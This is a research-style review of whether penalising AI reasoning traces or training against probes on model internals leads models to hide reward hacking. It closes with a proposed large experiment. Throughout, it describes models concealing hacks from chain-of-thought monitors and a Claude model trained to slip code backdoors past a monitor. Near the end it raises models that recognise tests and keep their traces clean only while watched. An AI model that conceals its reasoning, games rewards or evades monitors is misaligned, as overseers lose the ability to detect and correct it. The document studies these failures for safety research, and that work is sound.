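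Most of the evidence also comes from small models or from models that researchers had damaged on purpose. In those cases the researchers knew what the model was hiding and could check whether it had stopped. A frontier model can do far more reasoning without writing it down, and Anwar and colleagues say that the gains still need to be tested on models with that ability, and under further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. The amount of computation could also be an obstacle. Scoring every output under every trace in a group of 16 takes 256 calculations per prompt, and the method has yet to be extended to agents that take many steps.

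None of these experiments could rule out rare concealment. In the coding repair, each model made 768 test attempts, so a model that hides something in one attempt in a thousand would have a 46% chance of never doing so during the test.

The mutual-information reward also doesn't encourage a model to disclose motives that leave its output unchanged, because it rewards only information about the output. If a model would write the same correct program with or without a misaligned aim, mentioning the aim in its trace wouldn't make the program easier to predict, so leaving it out wouldn't lower the reward.

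## Is the rule too broad?

A flat ban on training thoughts would also forbid the mutual-information reward, which made traces more informative in several experiments. Some people would accept that loss, because they expect any exception to grow. Others think developers can safely train on some thoughts, or on some internal activations, if they keep other ways of checking the model.

### Who holds which view

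The best case for Mowshowitz's absolute rule rests on the incentives of AI companies. Penalising bad thoughts makes a model look better straight away, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people, as Mowshowitz points out. A company that allows exceptions will keep finding reasons for new ones, and it may not notice when one goes wrong, because the main symptom is that the monitor raises few alarms. Mowshowitz doesn't expect better monitors to solve this. Marius Hobbhahn warned about training against a static monitor, but Mowshowitz thinks training against one that developers keep updating would have essentially the same effect. He gives no experimental evidence for that.

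*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, because it too rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to detect. If Wentworth is right, Mowshowitz's distinction is between two risky practices, and every AI company already depends on training on outputs.

OpenAI advises against strong, direct pressure on traces until researchers understand it better, and its researchers hoped that someone would find a way to optimise traces without the drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar advice. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls trace monitoring one layer of defence among several and recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", not to train traces to "look nice". This position fits the experiments best, since the damage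 depended on the strength of the penalty, how long training lasted and what else was rewarded. But OpenAI's advice doesn't quantify "strong", and all else is seldom equal when a penalty would fix a problem that customers complain about.

The third position is that training on thoughts or internals can be acceptable if the developer keeps some reliable methods of checking the model out of training. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* presents Daniel Kokotajlo's version: developers may train on an imperfect measure of good behaviour, provided they keep other measures and never train on those or anything similar. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively agrees. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, also agrees, at least for research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that a model's internals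 might reveal things its behaviour can't, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He adds that if the model has a good alternative to beating a detector, the detector only has to be harder to beat than the alternative is to learn.

### Do held-back detectors still work?

Suppose a developer has two detectors, A and B, that each catch 900 of the same 1,000 hacks. The developer trains against A and keeps B for checking. In the worst case, the hacks A catches disappear, and the kinds it misses become more common until the model hacks as often as before.

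B's recall on the new hacks depends on how far its failures overlap with A's. If the two sets of failures are independent, B missed about 10 of the 100 hacks that A missed, and it will catch about 90% of the new ones. If B missed 80 of those 100, it will catch only 20%. Its recall before training was 90% in both cases, so the developer couldn't have predicted the drop from that figure alone.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* points out that detectors can also degrade together when a developer trains against just one of them. With enough labelled examples, a developer can measure shared blind spots before training, but joint degradation only appears afterwards.

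Some evidence suggests that a varied set of detectors is harder to beat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put backdoors in code without alerting a monitor. One monitor read only the code, and another also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained against either monitor alone, the model learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor. After training against both, reasoning no longer helped the model insert backdoors without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This was a hard test, since training directly rewarded misbehaviour. But the model dates from early 2025, and newer ones can do much more reasoning without writing it down.

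Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, objects to training on internals because it leaves developers with nothing further back to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the trace, and one who trains on the trace can still check the internals. After training on internals, good readings might only mean that the internals have become misleading. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many methods, and that some may still work when a simple probe fails. He also says that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector, so interpretability may not yet be much use as a final check. If so, developers have less to lose by training on internals, though they also lack a strong final check to keep in reserve.

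### How much selection does each use apply?

Developers can put a detector in the reward, use it to choose between finished models, or use its results only as a reason to investigate. Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so the number of verdicts that shape the final model gives a rough upper limit on how much selection the detector has applied.

| Use of the detector | What follows a bad verdict | Verdicts that shape the final model |
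|---|---|---|
| In the reward | That attempt earns less | 512,000, for 1,000 steps of 512 attempts |
| Choosing between runs | The developer discards the model and trains another | 5 or 6 on average, in the example below |
| Prompting an investigation | Staff look for the cause and fix it | One for each alarm they act on |

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) gives a toy calculation in which choosing between finished models gives a 50% chance of an aligned one and training against the test gives about 10%. In the calculation, 18% of all models pass the test, so a developer who keeps training new models until one passes will need to train 5.6 on average. The two methods differ in the kind of selection as well as the amount, because a developer choosing between finished models discards those that fail and does not use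 the test results to train the next one.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first to manage it probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster and pays the first person who brings him a translation, but that person may have looked it up.

The 50% figure assumes that some of the developer's training ideas work and that they succeed or fail independently. One reader objected that alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. If none work, every model is misaligned, but each still has a 10% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one has passed. The developer would need an average of 10 attempts to get a pass instead of 5.6, and would find it hard to tell that difference from bad luck.

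A weak test also helps very little. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott suggests combining several independent tests. A model that passed five tests of this quality would have a 24% chance of being aligned, if the tests were independent.

Developers also adjust their training recipe based on how earlier models scored, which adds selection with every round. MacDermott acknowledges this but notes that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to a validation test is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training objective. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions whether training and validation are separate. An ordinary training objective already contains many measures that correlate with alignment, so developers have to choose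 which measures to add and which to save for validation. Saving one preserves their ability to measure alignment, but may mean more failed models and more retraining.

Investigating a monitor's alarms puts the least selection pressure on the model. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post by williawa, describes a careful version. The developer watches a probe for reward hacking and halts training when the readings rise. Staff find the environments the model learned to exploit, fix them, and restart from a copy saved before the hacking began. The model never receives a reward for a low reading, and the restart removes what it learned from the hack. The commenter accepts that an undetectable hack could still arise by chance and survive, because no alarm would lead anyone to fix it.

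An intermediate option, from *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, is to have a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turn the description into a written principle, and train the model to follow it. The detector then influences what the model learns, but the model isn't rewarded just for avoiding detection.

### Are activations different from text?

The evidence for claim 6, that the warning also applies to internal activations, is mixed so far. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites earlier work in which training against probes produced honesty in some cases and evasion in others. The result depended on the detector, the pressure applied, and how strongly regularisation held the model to its starting behaviour.

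The way the probe enters training probably matters. Let q be the probe's reading for an attempt. If the developer subtracts it from the reward, the update is proportional to

(R − λq − group average) × ∇ log π,

where R is the reward without the probe, λ is the size of the penalty, the group average includes the penalties, and ∇ log π is the change to the weights that makes the attempt more likely. The probe only supplies a number that makes the update larger or smaller. If the developer adds q to the training loss instead, the update also contains the term

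−α∇q,

where α sets its strength. This term moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the reading fastest. Williawa argues that a small shift in the activations will usually do that more easily than a change in behaviour, so this method tends to break the probe.

For the first method, williawa is more optimistic. In williawa's example, 17 of 32 attempts are hacks and the probe flags 16 of them. Of the 16 attempts that escape the penalty, 15 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. That is right about the first update, but the missed hack also earns the full reward, and hacks like it can become more common in later updates. OpenAI's monitor was also accurate at the start, and its penalty on traces worked for a while, so this argument is no reason to expect probes to do better in the long run.

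A commenter on Nanda's post makes the opposite guess, that training with gradients through a probe might break only that probe, while pressure through the reward might teach the model habits that also defeat other probes.

A stronger reason to treat activations differently is that developers can fit a new probe after training. People also don't read activations directly, so penalising what a probe detects damages less of the evidence that human auditors use. This advantage is only partial, because the penalty still changes which reasoning traces the model writes.

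Nanda worries most about developers who keep retraining the probe while they train the model, say every 100 steps. He thinks this would probably make the method more effective, but it might also produce a model whose activations no probe can read. If the probe never changes, there is more hope that a new one will work afterwards.

### The Goodfire dispute

Much of this argument concerns Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by its co-founder Tom McGrath, proposes using those tools to decide what a model learns from each piece of training data. In one example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate-speak learns both the maths and the accent. Goodfire wants to split the training update into parts people can label, keep the maths and drop the accent. McGrath says simply deleting the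 accent part fails because the model learns another way to express it, but that other algorithms work.

Goodfire's first large demonstration targeted hallucination, or stating false things as facts. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), one pair of probes finds and classifies suspect claims in a model's answer. The model then tries to retract or correct each claim, and a separate pair of probes grades the attempt and supplies the reward. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when it ran alongside the probes. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model.

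The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore change its score only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. In effect, the frozen copy and its probe score text, and a commenter on Nanda's post observed that many ordinary reward models are also basically a language model with a probe on its last layer. Goodfire's method therefore seems less radical than its critics suggest, but the result is also weaker evidence about whether a model would learn to disguise its own activations if training put direct pressure on them.

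Hallucination is also a fairly easy case, because a model that lacks a fact can still earn the reward honestly by answering "I don't know". On a hard coding problem, there may be no honest way to earn the reward.

Satya Benson's *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (February 2026) asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One commenter argued that choosing among the labelled parts of an update is safe only if people can interpret every part correctly, and that because they can't, the selection pressure shifts to whatever they don't understand. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Critics also value the slow process of training a model, testing it and starting again, which McGrath calls "guess-and-check" and wants to replace. They think its inefficiency helps keep a model's internals from becoming misleading, because training doesn't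 reward internals for merely looking good.

McGrath accepts that training a model with interpretability tools could make them less reliable for testing it. He suggests training with fast tools and testing with slower, more thorough ones, but warns that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which limits their independence. He calls all the possible solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

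The critics' larger fear is that frontier companies will adopt the method before anyone has done that testing. Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future because changing their training systems would be enough of a nuisance that companies would do it only for major gains. A commenter replied that adding a probe to the reward would take "at most a few days", and Nanda partly conceded the point.

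### Does it matter when the training happens?

An earlier argument is that the danger comes from the order of training. If a developer trains a model against a detector and then resumes training for ability, the model can acquire new bad habits, and those the detector misses will survive the next round. Over many rounds, this selects for habits that are hard to detect. The proposed remedy is to train against the detector once, at the end, and to evaluate an earlier copy of the model that never had this training.

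Keeping the earlier copy is a sensible precaution, since its traces and activations remain as informative as they were. But one phase of reinforcement learning already contains thousands of updates, each selecting among new attempts. On Anwar and colleagues' programming task, concealment became dominant after about 400 steps of a single phase.

Williawa would rather train against detectors early in training, when the model is less capable and, in williawa's view, more likely to acquire good motives that last. A commenter on williawa's post credits Herbie Bradley with another suggestion, to start training on a detector once it has lost nearly all its value as an independent test. That would waste less of the detector's value, but a detector that can no longer tell good models from bad ones will also be a poor guide for training.

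### What if developers leave the thoughts alone?

Training only on outputs might leave a model with two characters. The assistant that customers talk to may be kind and honest, while the reasoning reads like a detached planner working out what such an assistant should say. Training would then reward the planner for predicting good behaviour, and might never strengthen good motives. A developer who wants a single character would have to shape the reasoning as well.

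This argument is speculative. OpenAI's models have fairly stable characters even though their traces often sound like a planner's. A developer could also train the character on outputs alone and hope it extends to the reasoning. But if it did, the trace would change as much as if the developer had trained it directly, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this kind of spillover can lead a model to conceal its reasoning.

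Leaving a model's thoughts alone doesn't guarantee that they will be honest either, as Evan Hubinger warned. He agreed that it was probably better not to optimise traces, but worried that people were treating this as a "panacea". The Frontier Model Forum similarly expects that highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Some people conclude that developers lose less by training on traces if the traces will become unreliable anyway. Others argue that traces may be informative for only a few years, and that penalising them could shorten that time.

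### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts, and a clear result in each should change somebody's mind. Schoen and Nanda disagree about whether training on one internal measure would ruin the others, and williawa and the commenter on Nanda's post disagree about which way of using a probe does wider damage. Mowshowitz's prediction about updated monitors is also a claim about facts.

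Such results wouldn't settle other disagreements, which are about who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain. Schoen thinks companies will use any helpful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda worries more that a taboo based on untested assumptions will stop promising research. They could agree that a method has a 5% chance of leaving developers unable to detect deception and still disagree about whether to use it.

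The disagreement over everyday faults is partly about facts and partly about values. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats training away careless work and reward hacking as more acceptable than training away scheming, and suggests that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. The objection is that training away everyday faults is the most likely way for developers to lose readable evidence of scheming. Whether a model that learns to hide everyday faults will also hide scheming is a factual question. How much reward hacking a company should tolerate to keep that evidence depends on how much it values the warning.

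## What experiments would settle the question?

One large study could settle most of the factual disputes about penalising thoughts, at least for models that outside researchers can train. So far, researchers have tested the six claims behind the warning piecemeal. Anwar and colleagues came closest to such a study, comparing the task reward alone, a penalty on thoughts, and a penalty combined with the mutual-information reward for informative traces. But they used only three environments, with no more than three seeds each in the main comparison.

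The design below keeps those three arms and adds two. The random penalty, the settings, the numbers of runs and the predictions are new proposals, and nobody has run the full study.

### Five ways to train the same model

Every run in the main comparison uses the same starting model and the same tasks, and only the reward differs. As before, T is the task reward, λ is the size of the penalty, and F is 1 if the monitor flags the trace.

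| Arm | Reward | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | T | Measures how uninformative traces become without any penalty |
| Penalty on thoughts | T − λF | Tests the warning itself |
| Penalty on outputs | T − λG, where G is 1 if the monitor flags the output | Measures spillover from outputs to traces |
| Random penalty | T − λS, where S copies the flags but assigns them to random attempts | Measures the effect of a noisier, lower reward |
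| Penalty plus informativeness | T − λF + the mutual-information reward | Tests whether the extra reward prevents concealment |

Testing a penalty on outputs matters because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that it can lead to concealment too. If penalising outputs damages reasoning traces as much as penalising the traces themselves, a developer gains little by penalising only outputs.

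*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* calls for controls that apply a matched amount of pressure, and the random penalty is one such control. Each run with the random penalty is paired with a run that has the penalty on thoughts. If the monitor flags 30% of attempts at step 200 of the run with the penalty on thoughts, the program penalises a random 30% of attempts at step 200 of the random-penalty run.

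A random penalty lowers every strategy's expected reward equally, so it doesn't change which strategy is best, but it does make the reward noisier. With a λ of 1 and a flag rate of 30%, it adds a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The task reward itself has a variance of only 0.25 if half of attempts pass the visible tests. A model might take longer to discover a hack with that much noise, and without this arm, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that penalising its thoughts had stopped it from hacking.

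The experimenter also has to decide which tokens the penalty affects. The penalty normally makes the whole attempt less likely, including the code, so it directly discourages open hacking. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues applied the update from the mutual-information reward only to the trace tokens. A few extra runs could restrict the penalty the same way. Any change in hacking would then have to come from what the trace says, or from changes to the weights that produce both the trace and the code.

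### What to vary

Testing every combination of settings would take tens of thousands of runs. Choosing one central setting, running all five arms there with 30 seeds each, and then changing one factor at a time would take far fewer. The extra runs in the table include a new task-only arm wherever the changed factor would affect that arm.

| Factor | Central setting | Other settings | Extra runs |
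|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | λ of 1 on every task | λ of 0.1 on every task; λ of 1 on a tenth of tasks; λ of 1 on a hundredth of tasks | 90 |
| Profit from the hack | Honest work passes 50% of the time | 20%; 90% | 120 |
| Need for written reasoning | The hack needs no working out | The hack usually fails without a trace | 60 |
| Monitor | Fixed | Retrained every 100 steps | 30 |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | About a quarter of that; about four times that | 120 |
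| Misbehaviour at the start | 10% of attempts | 1%; 0.1% | 120 |

Two of the dose settings, a λ of 0.1 on every task and a λ of 1 on a tenth of the tasks, deliver the same total penalty. In the worked example from earlier, an openly hacking model had no reason to change until λ reached about 0.18, a threshold that only the second setting exceeds, and only on the penalised tasks. If the two settings have different effects, a developer can't judge an accident by its total dose alone. Anthropic's largest accident, which affected three groups of tasks, may be more like the second setting.

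Experimenters could also vary the need for written reasoning by using looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. More loops let the model do more unwritten computation without changing its size. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two such models on eight tasks. Going from four loops to eight changed how monitorable they were, and those changes did not correlate significantly with changes in trace length or success rate. Training the same looped model with a penalty on its thoughts at each number of loops would show whether it hides more when it has less need to write its reasoning down.

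The case for testing an updated monitor comes from *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), which used monitors that read a model's internals. When the penalty was part of the training loss, the best monitor kept hacking near zero in two runs but failed in the third. By step 720, all the monitors used this way had stopped flagging a supplied set of known hacks at their original thresholds, even in the runs where hacking was rare. The paper suggests recalibrating or updating the monitors during training but does not test this.

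The quality of the monitor also matters. In *HackTrace*, a penalty based on seven literal features left cheating at 10.5% after 120 steps. A monitor that combined those features with others held cheating to 1.2%, and the model did not learn to evade it within 240 steps. The proposed study should therefore repeat its main comparison with at least one better and one worse monitor if the budget allows.

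Each run should last at least 1,200 steps. In Anwar and colleagues' programming task, the penalty appeared to work for about 400 steps before hacking returned, so a run that stopped at step 120 would not have shown the reversal.

### What to measure

Experiments should use hidden tests or known exploits to label misbehaviour, and people should check a sample of the labels by hand. Honest work needs to be defined especially carefully. Under the best penalty in *HackTrace*, about 31% of attempts counted as honest passes, but only 16% to 17% of attempts also passed a hidden check.

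Recall should be measured by having a monitor read the traces. The monitor should come from a different model family and never have been part of any reward. Its threshold should be reset for each run so that it flags 5% of honest attempts. Otherwise, a monitor that merely flagged more attempts of every kind would appear to have improved.

A monitor's recall on single attempts can understate its usefulness to a developer. If a model uses the same hack 1,000 times and the monitor catches 1% of them, staff will almost certainly see at least one example and can then fix the task. The study should therefore also count how many kinds of hack the monitor catches at least once.

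The experimenter should read activations with two probes, one fitted before training and one fitted afterwards. Testing them on known hacks, like those in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, shows whether a probe still works on a model that seldom hacks. A model can improve while the probe stops working, and the developer would then have no warning if the hacking came back.

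Experiments should include tasks on which the model was never penalised, some very similar to the penalised tasks and others quite different. For instance, a model penalised on programming could be tested as a customer-support assistant with a product defect to disclose.

**Persistence.** After the penalty ends, training should continue on the task reward alone for at least as long as the penalty lasted. The rewards in the earlier worked example suggest that openness would return slowly. The unspoken hack earned 0.70 more than the open one under the penalty, while the open hack earned 0.15 more without it. In the replicator equation, the ratio between two strategies changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so recovery would take nearly five times as long as the damage did (0.70 / 0.15). If both hacks earned the same reward without the penalty, openness would never return.

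When Anwar and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for longer traces, recall stayed below 4%. But that training also left out the task reward, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed the penalty and changed nothing else.

Researchers should fix all these definitions in advance and save the model at regular intervals. Zhou and Tao chose their rule for when heavy hacking begins after seeing the data, though nine versions of the rule picked out the same runs. They also didn't keep the intermediate models or the suspicion scores for each step, so they could analyse the final readings but not how those readings developed.

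### What would count for and against each claim

In the next table, a run counts as concealment if the model hacks in at least 10% of attempts and the held-back monitor's recall is less than half the average for the task-only arm.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty on thoughts can produce concealment | Hacking continues, and recall ends lower than in both the task-only and random-penalty arms | At full dose, hacking stops or recall stays level with those arms in every environment |
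| It usually does | At least 21 of 30 varied environments end in concealment | At most 9 of the 30 do |
| It does so at doses that occur in real training | At the doses developers report, recall falls or a rare thought becomes much rarer | At those doses, the results rule out both a 10-point fall in recall and a halving of the rare thought |
| The habit carries over to other tasks | Recall also falls on tasks that were never penalised, compared with the random-penalty arm | Recall falls only on the penalised tasks |
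| The outcome is worse than leaving the thoughts alone | Undetected hacks make up a larger share of attempts than in the task-only arm, either during the penalty or afterwards | They make up the same share or a smaller one throughout |
| The same holds for internal activations | After training against one probe, new probes miss hacks that continue | Hacking falls, and new probes catch what is left |

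Testing whether concealment is the usual outcome would take a separate set of runs. Thirty seeds on one programming task would show how often concealment occurs on that task. To learn about tasks in general, researchers would need to choose 30 environments before finding out how easily a model can hack them, then train one penalised and one task-only model in each, for 60 more runs. If concealment occurred in 75% of such environments, the study would have an 80% chance of finding it in at least 21. A result between 10 and 20 would leave the question undecided, but developers would still learn that they can't predict the outcome from the penalty alone.

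Testing the claim about activations would take another 60 runs, because the penalty can be applied through either the reward or the loss. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, subtracting the monitor's reading from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs, whether the monitor was the paper's own or an ordinary linear probe. Adding the penalty to the loss, which lets training change the activations directly, mostly failed in the end. This fits williawa's argument for using the reward, but the result comes from only three seeds per method.

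### How many attempts?

The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. A study with 80% power detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. At 5% significance, it reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each arm then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts. For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200.

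| Change to detect | Attempts needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Recall falls from 90% to 80% | 200 misbehaving attempts |
| Recall falls from 90% to 85% | 680 misbehaving attempts |
| A thought in 0.1% of traces disappears | 8,000 |
| A thought in 0.1% of traces becomes half as common | 47,000 |
| A thought in 0.01% of traces becomes half as common | 470,000 |

The figures for recall count only misbehaving attempts. If a model hacks in 5% of attempts, the experimenter needs 4,000 attempts to get 200 hacks.

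Rare thoughts need such large samples because few traces contain them. A thought that occurs in 0.1% of traces would appear about 47 times in 47,000, or about 24 times if its rate halved. The search also has to be accurate. A program that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traces would add about 470 false alarms to those 47 real cases, so someone would have to read several hundred traces in each arm.

### Why runs matter more than attempts

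These figures assume that every attempt is independent, but attempts from the same trained model share whatever habits it happened to learn. The experiment is meant to measure how a penalty affects training, so each complete training run counts as one observation, however many attempts the experimenter collects afterwards.

Zhou and Tao's six runs with a penalty on early commitment show how much this matters. For each version of the penalty, roughly 70% of the variation in whether an attempt was a hack came from which run it belonged to. The effective number of independent attempts is

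N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the total number of attempts, m is the number per run, and ρ is that 70%. For three runs of 128 attempts each, this is 384 / (1 + 127 × 0.7), or about 4. Zhou and Tao note that even if all three runs with one penalty hacked heavily and all three with another didn't, the result would not be significant (p = 0.1). With a perfect split, it takes four runs per arm to get below 5%.

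The next table gives the runs needed in each arm to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. Nobody knows how much recall would vary between runs at the proposed settings, so it includes two possibilities. (When the number of runs is very small, an exact calculation would add one or two.)

| Hacks tested in each run | Runs per arm if recall varies little (standard deviation of 5 points) | Runs per arm if it varies more (15 points) |
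|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46 |
| 200 | 5 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 36 |

Testing 2,000 hacks per run instead of 200 reduces the number of runs needed by at most one. Thirty seeds would be plenty if runs end up similar, but slightly too few if they don't. A small pilot could measure this variation before the full study.

Both cases have precedents. *HackTrace* used 16 pairs of runs with matching seeds and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results were consistent enough to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points in cheating between two monitors. If its hack rates had varied as much as Zhou and Tao's did, 16 runs per arm could have reliably detected only differences of about 45 points or more. One of the models that Yan and Hewitt trained on a faulty coding reward scored 0.27 ± 0.27 over three seeds, which is compatible with almost any conclusion.

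The whole study comes to 810 runs. Each of Zhou and Tao's ten 120-step runs took about 20 hours of computing on A100 chips. If each run were ten times as long, 810 runs would take about 160,000 hours and cost a little over $300,000, assuming $2 an hour. Most academic groups couldn't afford that, but it would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer.

### What only developers can do

Outside researchers can't rerun a frontier model's training, so only developers can test directly whether a real accident changed the model's traces. The cleanest test is to repeat the training with graders that can't see the traces. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even this test compares only one run with another, so a difference could be due to chance.

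A developer could use less compute by saving a copy of the model partway through reinforcement learning and training it from there several times, with the graders seeing the traces in half of the runs. Repeating the runs would give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. This approach would miss any damage done before the copy was saved, so it suits accidents that happened late in training.

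Developers could also track rare thoughts during training. Redwood Research's reviewer wanted OpenAI to repeat its experiments on graded traces, but test for properties closer to the worrying ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions misaligned aims. A developer could save 50,000 random traces at regular intervals and search each batch for the same list of thoughts. If a thought became rarer only where graders saw the traces, the penalty would be the most likely cause. Frontier training runs produce more than enough traces for this.

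Finally, developers could publish how much the traces changed the rewards during training. The 8% figure for Anthropic's accident, which Redwood Research discusses, covers only exposure, meaning how often graders could see the traces. Redwood Research's reviewer suggests scoring the same attempts with graders that can and can't see the trace. The average difference, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training, indicates how much of the reward the trace explains. But if the trace raises some scores and lowers others, the average could be zero despite a large effect. The standard deviation of the difference avoids this problem, and the reviewer uses it elsewhere in the review.

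The dose also depends on the total amount of reinforcement learning, which companies treat as a commercial secret. They could give the total to an outside auditor, who would publish only the dose.

### Would the proposed disclosures help?

In the November 2026 version of their proposal, Davies and Bearman ask developers to report five indicators with each major model. They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each on qualities such as how informative it was and whether outsiders could verify it. About ten researchers commented on the top choices.

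| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders | Some access by agreement, as when companies gave raw traces to the evaluation group METR |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily people can follow the traces | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report on this, but only Google DeepMind uses the proposed score |
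| Faithfulness | Several tests of whether traces reflect the model's real reasoning, before and after post-training | None of the three reports a full set |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitoring system | All three report results, on different tests |
| Uplift | How well monitors do with actions only, traces only, and everything | All three report results, on different tasks |

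Published measurements of faithfulness before and after post-training would be especially useful, because they would help separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of a new architecture or better training on text. Detection rates would show whether the problem is getting worse from one model to the next.

But none of the five indicators covers whether the traces affected the reward. Outsiders could see that a model's traces had become less informative, but they would have no way to connect this to a penalty. Adding the dose would let researchers check, across many releases, whether models with more exposed training lost more monitorability. Other differences between the models would still make this much weaker evidence than an experiment.

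Developers currently run most of these tests themselves and in different ways. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat their audit with deeper access. Disclosure alone may not change much. OpenAI drew a good deal of criticism after it reported that GPT-6 Astra was considerably harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway.

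### Which of Kokotajlo's questions have answers?

After OpenAI's March 2025 study, Daniel Kokotajlo listed questions for researchers to pursue, and Mowshowitz reprinted them. Researchers have since made progress on most of them.

| Question | Answer by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do models always end up using the most rewarded strategies, or can they avoid them for good if they never try them? | Partly answered. Some runs kept hacking low to the end, but the runs were short. |
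| What do the traces look like when a model learns a strategy that breaks its rules? | Largely answered for small models. Many traces discuss the stated task and never mention the hack, and others rationalise it. |
| Does it matter if the model knows that someone reads its traces? | Yes, for some models. It made little difference in early 2026, but GPT-6 Astra can make its traces less revealing. |
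| Can a model hide bad behaviour from a monitor without any training to do so? | Sometimes. Recent models do this better than earlier ones but struggle to keep it up over very long traces. |
| What if one model does the reasoning and another writes the answer? | Partly answered. In Yan and Hewitt's tests, hacks survived the handover, but they separated the two only after training. |
| What if a program paraphrases the trace? | Partly answered. Paraphrasing did not hurt Claude Mythos Preview's maths, but this tested a finished model. |
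| How do all these effects change with scale? | Mostly open for penalties on thoughts. |

The answers about awareness and hiding have changed with new models. OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models struggled to control their traces was reassuring for only about six months. A model's control over its traces is also an imperfect measure of its ability to conceal its reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the instructions the models had to follow and the monitoring test the researchers used.

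OpenAI has studied how monitorability changes with the amount of thinking time, reinforcement learning and training on text. Outside researchers could run the proposed study with the tests that Guan and colleagues released. There is still no curve that relates the amount of penalty to the damage it does, for models of several sizes.

The proposed study would produce that curve only for 8-billion-parameter models, and repeating the dose runs at the other two sizes would take another 180. Its longer runs and different starting rates would help answer Kokotajlo's question about strategies a model never tries. It wouldn't test paraphrasing or split models, each of which would need 30 more runs with the penalty and 30 with the task reward alone.

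### What experiments on present models can't show

The study could show that concealment depends on model size up to, say, 32 billion parameters, but that trend might not hold for larger models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was far better at silent reasoning than forecasts from a few months earlier had predicted. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports have attributed this partly to a looped design, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed the design. A trend measured on models with ordinary architectures might not have shown that such a jump was coming. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post about the model's system card, says that monitoring traces will probably never be easier than it is now. If so, results from present models describe conditions unusually favourable to monitoring.

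No experiment can rule out very rare concealment. If a search of 47,000 traces finds no examples of a particular thought, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.006% (3 / 47,000, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a billion traces would contain roughly 64,000 examples.

The study also depends on misbehaviour that someone can label without reading the trace. Hidden tests can catch programs that special-case the visible tests, but there is no such test for a plan to gain power later, especially if the model behaves perfectly in the meantime. Researchers would have to assume that models conceal such plans in much the same way as they conceal reward hacks.

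That assumption is weakest for a model that conceals things on purpose. The experiments measure what training rewards, and most of the models in them were probably too weak to reason about the experiment itself. A more capable model could recognise a test and keep its traces informative until the test was over, so its results in the proposed study would look the same as an honest model's. Evan Hubinger warned that such a model wouldn't need a penalty on its thoughts to start hiding them.
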